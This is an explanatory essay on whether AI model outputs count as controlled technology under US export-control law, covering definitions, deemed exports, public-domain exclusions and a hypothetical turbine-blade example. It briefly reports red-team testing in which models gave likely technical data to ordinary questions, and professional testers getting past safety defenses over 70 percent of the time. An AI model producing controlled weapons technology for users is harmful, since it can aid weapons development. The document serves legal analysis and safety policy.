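# Are the Outputs of AI Models Controlled Technology Under National-Security Law?

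## How do governments control the spread of technical knowledge?

Most technical knowledge circulates freely. Governments restrict a small part of it, mainly knowledge of how to build and operate weapons and how to make civilian goods that have military uses. They use two kinds of law to do this. Secrecy law limits who may learn a piece of information, even among citizens. Export-control law limits what people may share with foreigners and on what conditions, but mostly leaves citizens free to share the same information with one another at home.

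Legislators and officials wrote these laws with people, companies and documents in mind. AI models now produce technical text for users worldwide, and it is unclear how much of that text the laws cover. The question became practical on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Much of the argument about that order depends on legal terms that predate the models.

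### Secrecy law

Classification is the best-known form of secrecy. An authorized official marks information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. In the United States, this system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act separately created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material and makes it secret regardless of who produces it.

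Patent secrecy orders also apply to private inventors, including those who have never worked for the government. The patent office normally publishes the inventions it patents. If a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

Secrecy law and export control overlap. The State Department's definition of technical data, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, includes classified information about military items and anything under an invention secrecy order. Under civilian export rules, an open patent application is ordinarily exempt because anyone can read it, but a secrecy order removes the exemption.

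### Export control

Governments control exports by requiring permission for some of them. A government publishes a control list, which describes goods and knowledge by their technical characteristics, such as the performance of a radar or the precision of a machine tool. Before sending something abroad, an exporter checks whether the list describes it, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient intends to do with it. Depending on the answers, the exporter may need a license, which is the government's authorization for that export.

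The United States runs two main systems of this kind. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose list is the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). The EAR's list is the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes the smaller roles of other agencies. For instance, the Energy Department controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

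Much of the content of these lists comes from international agreements. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty states agree on common lists of dual-use and military items, which each state applies through its own law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that states differ in how strictly they interpret the shared terms, so the same file may need a license in one member state but not in another.

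BIS can have jurisdiction over an item under the EAR without requiring a license for it. Nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as are items of US origin wherever they are. But an item needs a license only if a further provision requires one, and many ordinary goods, which the regulations label "EAR99", are not on the list.

Export control lists cover knowledge as well as goods. BIS defines an "item" as commodities, software and technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, and the Wassenaar definition is "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This can include blueprints, formulae, manuals and technical assistance. SIPRI explains that controls on technology attach to a particular listed item and generally apply only to information "required" to reach or exceed the performance that put the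 item on the list. If a radar is listed because of its range, the design of the component that gives it that range is likely to meet this test, but a drawing of the cabinet door is not.

The ITAR's counterpart to "technology" is "technical data," which includes information required to design, manufacture, operate, repair or modify a military item. Both systems exempt information that is already public, though they define "public" somewhat differently. The EAR also exempt the results of fundamental research and anything universities teach in their catalog courses, and the ITAR exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and colleges.

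### An engineer and a drawing

Suppose an engineer in Ohio works for a company that makes a radar on the Commerce Control List. She emails a supplier in Brazil an unpublished drawing of the component that gives the radar its range. Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so the email is an export even though no physical object crossed the border. Whether the company needed a license depends on why the drawing is on the list and on what the rules require for Brazil.

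In the afternoon she opens the same drawing on her screen for a colleague at the next desk, a Brazilian citizen in Ohio on a work visa. Although the drawing never leaves the building, the EAR calls this a "release" because the colleague has inspected it and learned the technology from it. Sharing the technology in conversation or in writing would also be a release. Any release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, here Brazil. If the company needs a license to email the drawing to Brazil, it will generally need one to show the drawing to this colleague.

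Whether someone is a "foreign person" depends on their legal status, not their birthplace or employer. BIS's definition excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected individuals, such as refugees. If the Brazilian colleague had held a green card, the conversation would not have been an export. The definition also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

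The EAR and the ITAR differ in how they treat people who have had more than one nationality. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50 Export*, is stricter and treats the release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the two rules. If an engineer was once an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian one, showing them a civilian drawing counts as an export to Canada, while showing them a military drawing counts as an export to both Canada and Iran. Employers and other holders of controlled knowledge therefore have to know a good deal about the citizenship and residency of the people they deal with.

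The treatment of encrypted files suggests that the rules are chiefly meant to control technology in a form people can read. A company may send unclassified technology abroad without making an export if it uses end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store the file in a country under a US arms embargo, because nobody on the way can read the file. Someone who hands over the password knowing that this will lead to an unauthorized release of the technology needs an authorization comparable to the one for the technology itself. Similarly, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which machines run.

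### Controls beyond the list

A control list is always somewhat out of date, so the regulations have other ways to restrict exports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides the EAR's controls into three kinds. Some apply to listed items, others to particular recipients, especially companies on BIS's Entity List, and the rest to end uses. The end-use controls are called "catch-all" controls because they can cover any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will help someone make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. An exporter also legally "knows" this if it is aware of a high probability that the item will be used this way, or if it deliberately avoids finding out.

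Export rules also restrict assistance, so a consultant can break them without handing over a controlled document. Under the EAR, US persons may not support the development of weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world. CSET notes that this holds even where all the underlying technology is published or entirely foreign. The ITAR similarly require authorization for "defense services", which include assisting or training a foreign person to develop or use a military item.

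Even when an exporter has no reason to suspect a problem, BIS can inform it, orally or in writing, that a transaction could involve a prohibited use or user. The exporter then needs a license for items that would otherwise not require one. A written notice of this kind is called an is-informed letter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists other letters that BIS sends companies, including supplier-list letters and "red flag" letters, which alert the recipient to a risky foreign party. The is-informed letter is the strongest of these because it creates a new license requirement.

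An is-informed letter also binds its recipient at once, whereas an ordinary change to the regulations often involves publishing a proposal and taking public comments. In 2022, BIS sent such letters to chip companies before issuing its October 7 controls on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in the headline described the letters as a way to get ahead of the agency's efforts to regulate emerging technologies. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

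### Models, weights and outputs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculation. Its developer starts with an architecture, which determines what calculations the program performs, and a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each round of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model's abilities result from the accumulation of these small shifts, not from anyone writing facts or skills into the weights. SIPRI therefore describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model.

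To answer a question, the program converts the user's prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The answer, which may be prose, computer code or something else, is the model output. In the basic case, the program does not look anything up in stored documents. Its answer to a question about a radar may reproduce a published page almost word for word, combine material from many sources, or be wrong.

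The weights are a file. Anyone who has that file, the architecture and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model outside the developer's control. Some developers publish their weights. Others, including Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell remote use. The customer sends a prompt to the server, which runs the model and returns only the answer. A customer in Brazil can use such a model daily without ever possessing any part of the file.

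The Commerce Control List briefly had an entry for model weights. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that same month BIS announced that it was rescinding it, and BIS never enforced it. BIS formally ended the rule only with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. This new rule deleted the entry for weights, number 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Weights can still be controlled in other ways, such as through the catch-all provisions or an is-informed letter.

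The "remote access" in the title of the November rule means access to chips, not remote use of a model. A company that rents chips in a foreign data center can train or run any model on them, while a company that uses a model remotely gets answers from a model that someone else trained and still holds. Even for chips, BIS put the new license requirement on the export or transfer of the hardware rather than on remote access itself. The requirement applies when the exporter knows that a data center will use the hardware to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

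### Three separate questions

Whether a model's outputs are "controlled" can mean at least three things, which people often confuse. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes some of them in discussing the June 2026 order, which might cover the weights alone, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any access to the running model. Using a model's answers to train a rival model is another issue.

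One question is whether a model's answer contains controlled technology. Suppose a foreign engineer asks a model how to build the component in the Ohio drawing, and the model produces a correct design that nobody has published. The controlled item is the radar. A lawyer would apply the definition of technology in the EAR, or of technical data in the ITAR, together with the exemptions for public information, and read the answer against the list entry for the radar, much as if a human consultant had written it. The model's other capabilities, and whether the model itself is on any list, would not matter to that reading.

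Another question is whether letting a foreigner use the model amounts to exporting the model itself. This question arises even if the same engineer asks only for a pancake recipe, which no control list covers. The answer depends on the definitions of export and release, and on whether BIS requires a license for the model or some part of it.

The remaining question is whether a large collection of answers counts as technology for developing an AI model. In distillation, a company puts a very large number of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, so that the new model acquires some of the strong model's abilities. Each answer, such as a solved algebra problem or a few lines of working code, may be as innocent on its own as the recipe. Here the definition of technology has to be applied to a whole dataset instead of a single reply, and the item being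 developed is the model instead of the radar.

The answers to these questions can differ even for the same text. If a US citizen in Ohio receives the radar design from a server in Virginia, the text may well be controlled technology, but no one has exported it, because a transfer within the United States is an export only if the recipient is a foreign person. If the Brazilian supplier receives it, both its content and the supplier's use of the model are at issue. If the supplier also saves it, along with a million other replies, to train a model, distillation is at issue too.

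## Can text written by a model be "technology" or "technical data"?

Whether a model's answer contains controlled information depends on the definitions of "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR. Neither definition mentions AI, so we have to check which parts of each one a model's answer can satisfy. Both sets of rules exempt published information. Whether a model's answers count as published is a separate, hard question, so we assume for now that nobody has published the text.

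### What the definitions cover

Under the EAR, BIS now defines technology as "information necessary for" the development, production or use of an item. "Use" has six elements: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An entry on the control list can cover only some of the six. Technology can take "any tangible or intangible form", so text on a screen meets this part of the definition.

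Under a note to the definition, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for developing or producing that item. So when a user pastes in an existing design and asks a model to improve it, the reply can be technology for a product that nobody has built yet.

The ITAR definition, in eCFR's *Technical data*, mainly covers information "required for" any of ten activities, including design, testing, repair and modification. The activity must concern a "defense article", which broadly means an item on the US Munitions List. Computer code, which makes up much of model output, is treated separately. Under the ITAR, software "directly related to" a defense article is technical data, whereas the EAR put software and technology in separate list entries. If a model writes a control program for a military engine, the program may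 be technical data if the engine is on the Munitions List, but it is software if the engine is on the Commerce Control List.

The ITAR definition of technical data excludes the general principles taught in schools and colleges, basic marketing information about what a defense article is for, and general system descriptions. A model can therefore explain how radar measures distance, or describe a fighter's radar in the detail a brochure would give, without producing technical data. The EAR definition of technology has no matching list of exclusions. Apart from the exemptions for public information and teaching, whether text is controlled technology under the EAR depends on the words "necessary" and "required".

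### "Necessary" and "required"

Commentators differ on whether the EAR and the ITAR use the word "necessary" or "required". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* uses "necessary" for both. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) uses "necessary" for the EAR and "required" for the ITAR. Rozenshtein quotes the EAR's "information necessary" and concludes that it arguably covers model outputs, but does not discuss "required".

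Bloomfield and colleagues' reading matches the text of the two definitions, but the EAR use both "necessary" and "required", at different stages. "Necessary" determines whether information is technology, and "required" then determines which technology the Commerce Control List controls, through the General Technology Note in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*.

"Required" is much narrower than "necessary". BIS applies it only to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In its example, the list covers product X if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer with production technologies A, B and C can make a version that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or above. The manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled version, so all five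 are necessary in the ordinary sense, but only D and E are "required".

A model's answer explaining A, B and C would therefore be technology, but the entry for product X would still not control it. Rozenshtein's argument shows only that outputs can be technology, which is the first stage of the analysis. That limit may not have mattered much for the June 2026 order, because an is-informed letter can require a license for items that the list does not control. Without such a letter, and setting aside the catch-all controls on weapons uses, a lawyer classifying an everyday answer would spend most of the time deciding whether it meets the definition of "required".

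The 400 MHz example makes "required" look more restrictive than it sometimes is. Some list entries contain no performance figure. BIS gives the example of an entry for certain military aircraft, where the controlled characteristic is military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for that purpose is "required", "regardless of significance", so a minor detail can count. Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product stays controlled when someone applies it to a product with looser controls. Technique D therefore stays controlled even if an engineer asks a model for it to make something ordinary.

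The meaning of "peculiarly responsible" is also unclear. BIS proposed to define the phrase in its proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the list of definitions that opens the final rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2016), does not include it. The nearest guidance concerns a related term, "specially designed", where BIS uses the same phrase and explains it as a "direct and proximate causal relationship" with the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends an encoded signal that could in principle be used to set off an explosive, but whose range and encoding fall short of what detonating equipment usually needs. By the same reasoning, a model's general explanation of radio remote controls would not be "required" technology merely because a bomb-maker could find it useful.

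The ITAR offer less guidance because their definition of technical data does not explain "required". The Munitions List also adds a condition. Its engine category, in the eCFR's text, covers technical data "directly related to" the listed engines and parts. Together, the two provisions cover information only if it is required for some defense article and directly related to the one in the entry.

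### Whether the author matters

An article in Just Security states plainly that export controls can apply to AI outputs. The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" both depend on what the information is for, regardless of whether a human engineer wrote it, someone photocopied it from a blueprint or an AI model generated it. The article argues that this reading fits the purpose of the rules, since a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* takes a similar view of training datasets, which it would classify by their informational content, whatever the file type.

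The wording of both definitions supports this argument. BIS counts what a person learns by inspecting a machine as technology, even though nobody has written anything. To exempt machine-written text, a court or an agency would have to read in a condition about authorship that neither definition contains. But the argument only removes one possible defense, and leaves open whether any particular answer is "required" for anything.

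Origin can still matter, because some list entries classify technology by its history. In the Commerce Control List's entry for jet-engine technology, as eCFR reproduces it, a cross-reference places "hot section" technology under the ITAR if the Defense Department principally funded its development. History can also matter for software. A developer can sometimes show that a program is not "specially designed" for a controlled item by producing documents from the time of its development, such as concept designs or marketing plans. If a model wrote the program in a few seconds at a user's request, the conversation may be the only such document.

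AI companies have treated the question as unsettled. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI asked that BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls either issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies did not need them (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI was asking for certainty and did not concede that its testers were exporting anything.

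Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the problem arises before a model's release, when a developer pays specialists to try to extract dangerous biological information from it. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals. The EAR control proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. If the model generates such information during a test, showing the transcript to a Canadian colleague in the same office is an export to Canada. That export may not need a license, because the rules are lenient toward allied countries for much of this material. Showing the same transcript to a colleague from a non-allied country could require one. If the transcript concerned an agent modified for military use, the ITAR would require authorization even for the Canadian.

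### The Law Reform Institute's test

The main public evidence that models can produce controlled information comes from a test described in the Just Security article and run by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles on the Munitions List. It used straightforward questions and no "jailbreaks", which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. An expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

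The institute presents this as a proof of concept, which is about right. A model that succeeded in "at least one category" may have failed in all the others, and the article gives no count of questions or of unsuccessful answers. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a roadmap, but this prevents other specialists from checking the expert's judgment, including the judgment that the information was not already public. Nobody manufactured anything from the answers to check that they were correct. The test also concerned the ITAR, so it isn't direct evidence of how often outputs would meet the more developed "required" test in the EAR.

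The institute's test does establish that an experienced reviewer found text in ordinary commercial models' answers to ordinary questions that he or she would have treated as technical data if a person had written it. The finding is more significant because the institute used no jailbreaks. The article cites research in which professional testers got past safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time, so a determined user would presumably obtain more than the institute did, though not necessarily more that is correct.

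### Three answers about a turbine blade

A jet engine's turbine blades spin in the very hot gas that leaves the combustion chamber. Blades that last there are difficult to make, and both control lists cover the knowledge of how to make them. Entry 9E003 of the Commerce Control List includes technology "required" for blades made from certain specially grown alloys, if the blades' endurance under heat and load exceeds a stated figure. The Munitions List covers hot-section parts specially designed for listed military engines, and the directly related technical data.

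Suppose a foreign engineer asks a model three questions about such blades. First she asks why engine makers cool them. The model replies that hotter gas lets an engine get more work from its fuel, that metal weakens as it heats up, and that passing cooler air through the blade allows the gas to be hotter than the metal could otherwise stand.

This is not technical data, because it is an engineering principle that universities commonly teach. Entry 9E003 of the EAR does not cover it either. It is arguably "necessary" in the loose sense that nobody could develop a modern blade without knowing it, but manufacturers whose blades fall well short of the listed endurance know it too, so it is in the same position as technologies A, B and C.

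Next she describes a blade she is trying to cast. The trial pieces keep cracking in the same place. The model lists four likely causes, explains how to tell them apart and suggests which part of the process to change first, but gives no figures.

This answer is hard to classify. The ITAR exclusions may not apply, because troubleshooting advice for one particular part is neither a classroom principle nor a general system description. If the blade is for a listed military engine, the advice could well be technical data. If it is for an airliner, classification under the EAR depends on whether the advice is what gets the blade past the listed endurance. Advice that solves a problem found only in blades above that threshold is probably "required", but advice that any foundry would give about any casting is not. Competent reviewers could disagree, and they would want to see the blade's design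 before deciding.

Finally she asks for a complete production method, and the model gives every step in order, with a setting for each. If a blade made this way exceeds the listed endurance and is for a commercial aircraft engine, the answer is technology "required" for its production. According to BIS's *Significant items*, a company needs a license to send hot-section technology of this kind anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Under a note in the list, production technology for gas turbine engines stays controlled even when someone uses it for repair or overhaul, though the note excludes instructions for jobs such as removing and replacing a whole engine module.

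It is less clear which agency would control the third answer. Under the cross-references in entry 9E003, the ITAR govern hot-section technology specifically designed for military purposes or developed principally with Defense Department funding. The EAR govern technology "when actually applied" to a commercial aircraft engine program. These tests fit a method developed inside an engine company, but the model's method has no budget, and nobody has applied it to any program. If the engineer mentioned a fighter in her prompt, that might be enough to put the method under the ITAR. If she mentioned no engine at all, the best reading is probably that the EAR apply, since they cover nearly all US technology that no other agency controls, but the entry does not quite fit the case. Entry 9E619 of the Commerce Control List might also apply. It covers technology required for military engines that are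 not on the Munitions List, and in GovInfo's text it refers back to the Munitions List for the rest.

### Wrong answers and vague ones

The third answer was easy to classify partly because we assumed it was correct. Models often produce text that reads like expert instruction but contains mistakes. Suppose one setting in the method is wrong, so every blade cracks on its first run.

On a literal reading of the EAR, the faulty method is not "required" technology, because it cannot be "peculiarly responsible" for achieving a performance level that it does not achieve. BIS's own example supports this reading. Technologies that take product X only to 399 MHz are not "required", however close they come to the controlled level. This objection is serious, and it would exclude much model output from the controls.

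An answer that contains an error can still include controlled technology. "Required" applies to a portion of the technology, so a reviewer has to look at the parts. If eleven of twelve steps are right, and three of those eleven separate a controlled blade from an ordinary one, the answer includes controlled technology despite the mistake. A skilled engineer may find the mistake in an afternoon. The definitions also cover development, and engineers develop things by trying designs that fail and correcting them. A flawed design that leads a competent team toward a working one may be more useful to them than a correct account of something they already knew.

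The objection is weaker still for code under the ITAR. Technical data includes software "directly related to" a defense article, and that part of the definition does not contain the word "required". A program for controlling a missile is directly related to the missile even if it has a bug. This is a little odd, because a faulty program might be technical data while an equally faulty paragraph describing the same calculation might not be.

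The greater difficulty is finding out whether an answer is wrong. When a company emails a drawing from its own factory, the fact that it has been making the part is good evidence that the drawing works. A model's answer comes with no such evidence. Someone has to build the part, or an expert has to judge from experience whether the method looks right. The Law Reform Institute relied on expert judgment. A provider that let answers through on the assumption that they were probably wrong would risk letting correct ones through, and that risk grows as models improve.

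Vague answers usually go wrong by leaving things out. The current EAR definition has only "information necessary", so a vague answer cannot be dismissed under it for not being "specific information". That phrase appears in the Wassenaar definition and in an older EAR text, which University of Washington's *Technology* still reproduces. The remaining test is whether the information is "required". Advice to control the cooling of the casting carefully would not help anyone cross the threshold, because it leaves out everything that distinguishes a good blade from a bad one. However, a short answer can still qualify if the one thing it supplies is what the engineer was missing.

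A long conversation is harder to classify than a single answer. Just Security's article compares a future model to an on-demand technical consultant that can revise designs and troubleshoot during a project. The engineer with the cracking blades could report the result of each trial and receive another suggestion, each too vague to matter alone, until she had worked out the production method in the third answer. Neither definition specifies whether a reviewer should classify each reply or the whole exchange. If the consultant were human, it would be sensible to review everything the client had been told, and it is difficult to see why a model should be different. But a check that examines one reply at a time would miss a method revealed over many replies.

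### Who classifies the answer

An exporter normally classifies its own products. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS for a classification, or ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a ruling on whether the ITAR apply. In an older version of the rules, EPIC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the State, Commerce and Defense Departments consult one another in doubtful cases. The process can be slow, but a company that makes a turbine blade needs to go through it only once and can rely on the result for years of shipments.

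Each answer from a model is a new text, so the provider cannot rely on an earlier classification. According to Just Security's article, deciding whether information is controlled takes hours of expert analysis, in which someone compares the technical details with the regulatory criteria. A model sends its answer in seconds, before any official has seen the text and ordinarily before any employee of the provider has. If someone later decides that the answer was controlled, the user will already have it. Who would then be liable is also disputed.

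The article also points out that the provider may not know the user's nationality or location, and that users can lie about both. This makes it hard to decide whether the provider needs a license, but whether the text is technology depends only on its content. The production method for the blade is the same technology whether the reader is in Toronto or Tehran, so a provider could in principle classify it without knowing anything about the user.

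The provider would still need a reliable way to identify controlled answers. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter inputs and outputs, but they generally designed these safeguards to catch content such as bomb-making instructions. A request about a casting defect looks like ordinary engineering work, and usually is. To separate the engineer's second answer from her third, a filter would have to recognize the listed endurance figure as the relevant threshold, estimate whether the proposed method would reach it, and judge whether anyone had already published the method. The article concludes that current automated systems cannot do this reliably. A provider could instead block all questions about turbine blades, but that would block the explanation of cooling taught to any engineering student as well as the production method.

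## Does it matter that the model learned from public sources?

A provider accused of exporting controlled information through its model can defend many of the model's answers on the ground that the information was already public. Developers train models largely on public text, and the models often repeat information from it. Even the Just Security article accepts that many outputs will fall outside the controls for this reason.

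Under both sets of rules, the defense depends on whether the public could already get the particular information in the model's answer. Public training data is not enough to establish that. An engineer who learned everything she knows from library books can still design a turbine blade that no book describes, and her design is unpublished technology.

### Two definitions of "public"

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples of ways to do this, including posting on a website open to the public. A manuscript also qualifies if its author sends it to a journal's editors or reviewers and intends it to become public.

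The ITAR's term is "public domain", and it is narrower. Information must be published and generally accessible through one of eight channels, which Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces beside the EAR rule. They are bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, releases approved by a government agency, and fundamental research at US universities. Leaving fundamental research aside for the moment, the two systems compare like this:

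| Where the information appeared | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Book in a public library | Excluded | Excluded |
| Published patent | Excluded | Excluded |
| Open conference outside the United States | Excluded | Not a listed channel |
| Manuscript under review at a journal | Excluded | Not a listed channel |
| Website open to everyone | Excluded | Disputed |

The last row matters most for AI models because much of their training text comes from the web. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites without access controls as public domain. The regulation itself does not mention websites. An online library is arguably a "library open to the public", but it is harder to argue that a hobbyist's forum is one.

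The main court decision on these channels is *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Stagg, a New York law firm, wanted to use technical data from bookstores and libraries as examples in talks and on its website. It feared prosecution because the State Department had said that data released without authorization did not count as public. The court held that information in a bookstore or library is in the public domain whether or not the government approved its release. The firm also wanted to know which internet sources qualify, but the court declined to decide because the firm's complaint had not mentioned the internet.

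Publication does not always end control, even under the EAR. Section 734.7 keeps certain encryption software subject to the regulations after publication, along with files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm. A model that reproduced such a file from a public website would be reproducing something the EAR still cover. Stony Brook University also warns that sending public information to a country under embargo may require a license.

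### Fundamental research

Both systems also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is roughly the basic and applied science that researchers ordinarily publish. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that the technology come out of the research and that the researchers intend to publish it. A journal does not have to accept the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the citizenship of the research team. The ITAR version covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company's laboratory could not use it.

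A customer who asks a chatbot about a cracked casting is not doing fundamental research. The case is harder when a Brazilian materials scientist at a US university uses a model in an openly published project and the model produces a new heat treatment for a listed alloy. If she intends to publish the treatment, it plausibly "arises during" her research, and the EAR do not apply.

However, under a note to the BIS rule, the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone releases to researchers so that they can do the research. The rule does not settle whether the note applies to the heat treatment. If the model is the researcher's instrument, like a microscope, the treatment is a result of her research. If the provider is more like an outside consultant, the provider supplied the treatment to her, and the note applies.

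### An answer that repeats a public document

Suppose the engineer from the last section asks for a complete production method for a turbine blade, and the model closely paraphrases a chapter of a handbook available in university libraries. Even if the method is exactly what the list entry describes, neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls it, because anyone can read the handbook.

Paraphrasing the handbook does not by itself take its information out of the public domain. In *Stagg*, the court said that public-domain material stays in the public domain when it is republished in a new typeface or with superfluous text removed, but not when its technical content is changed. If the model alters one of the handbook's settings, that part of the answer is no longer the handbook's information. An altered setting that is wrong may fail the "required" test, for the reasons given earlier. One that works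 better than the original is new technical data if the blade is for a listed military engine.

The provider would also have to find the handbook after the model has answered, because a model ordinarily has no record of which documents shaped its answer. Some training text may not have been public in the legal sense. If a developer bought a private archive of engineering reports, neither exclusion would cover an answer that repeats one of them.

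### An answer that assembles scattered facts

Now suppose no handbook contains the method. A journal article gives the alloy's composition, a patent describes the mold, a thesis in a library reports cooling rates, and the other steps are spread over a dozen more documents. The model combines this information into a method that works.

One view is that nobody has published this method. The Just Security article argues that models can turn dispersed public information into structured guidance, and so create controlled information that no single source contains. The State Department took a similar view of human compilers in 2013, when it wrote that a party could "seldom" aggregate public-domain data for application to a defense article without using proprietary information or creating a data set outside the public domain. In practice, a foreign engine maker with access to all of those documents,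 scattered among millions of others, may still not know how to make the blade.

The opposing view is that the combination isn't controlled because none of its elements was. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit partly supported this view in *Stagg*, where the law firm also planned to combine public items. The court held that information does not lose its public-domain status "simply because it is presented together with other information" that is also in the public domain.

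That holding covers what the court called "bare aggregation". The government had argued for an exception where the person combining the data intends to apply it to a defense article and has the expertise to do so. The court did not rule on the exception, because the firm's purposes were educational. An engineer who wants a working blade for a fighter engine is much closer to meeting it than the firm was. But the government's test does not fit her neatly, because it is written for one party with both the purpose and the expertise, and here the user has the purpose while the model supplies the expertise.

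Neither view works as a general rule. Engineers build most things from known parts and known physics, so if a combination of uncontrolled elements could never be controlled, hardly any design could be. If every text that differs from its sources counted as unpublished, a student's literature review would need the same scrutiny as a blueprint.

The court's distinction between form and content gives a better test. Printing extracts from fifteen documents one after another adds no technical content, but combining them into a working procedure usually does. If the article and the thesis deal with slightly different alloys, the cooling rate has to change to suit the composition, and the adjusted figure is in neither document. The knowledge that these particular steps work together in this order is also information. If that knowledge is unpublished and is what gets the blade past the listed endurance,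 it is itself "required" technology. On this reading, the model's procedure would often be controlled, but a list of references with a sentence on each would not be.

The same reasoning should apply to the EAR, whose section 734.7 has no special rule about aggregation. But *Stagg* interprets only the ITAR and binds only the lower federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that no item reveals on its own. For example, twenty unclassified delivery schedules might together show where a military unit is going.

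The comparison with classified compilations helps both sides. The government has long treated some combinations of information as more sensitive than their parts, and its test, whether the whole reveals something the parts do not, is close to the distinction between form and content. But the classification order includes this rule explicitly, and the export exclusions do not. Classification also depends on an official who examines the compilation and decides to protect it, whereas a similar export rule would require the provider to judge every assembled answer before sending it.

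### An answer found in no source

Models can also extrapolate beyond their training text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called such models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database" (quoted in Just Security). If a model proposes an addition to the blade alloy that nobody has described, and it works, the published-information and public-domain exclusions don't apply. The fundamental-research exclusion could still cover the university scientist's work, but it would not cover the work of a commercial engine maker that plans to keep the result secret.

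The answer is not controlled just because it is new. For example, a new way of polishing the blade that doesn't affect its endurance is unpublished, but it isn't "required" under the EAR entry for these blades.

It is hard to show that an answer has no public source. An automated search might find nothing because the idea is new, or because the only description is in a thesis that nobody has digitized. Under the ITAR, a copy in one public library could be enough to put the information in the public domain, even if the model's training text never included it. So a provider may discover months later that it was wrong to treat an answer as controlled, or as uncontrolled.

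### One user, and then everyone

A provider might also argue that every answer is already available to the public because anyone can open an account and ask the same question, much as anyone can subscribe to a magazine. The EAR and the ITAR both list unrestricted subscriptions among the ways information becomes public.

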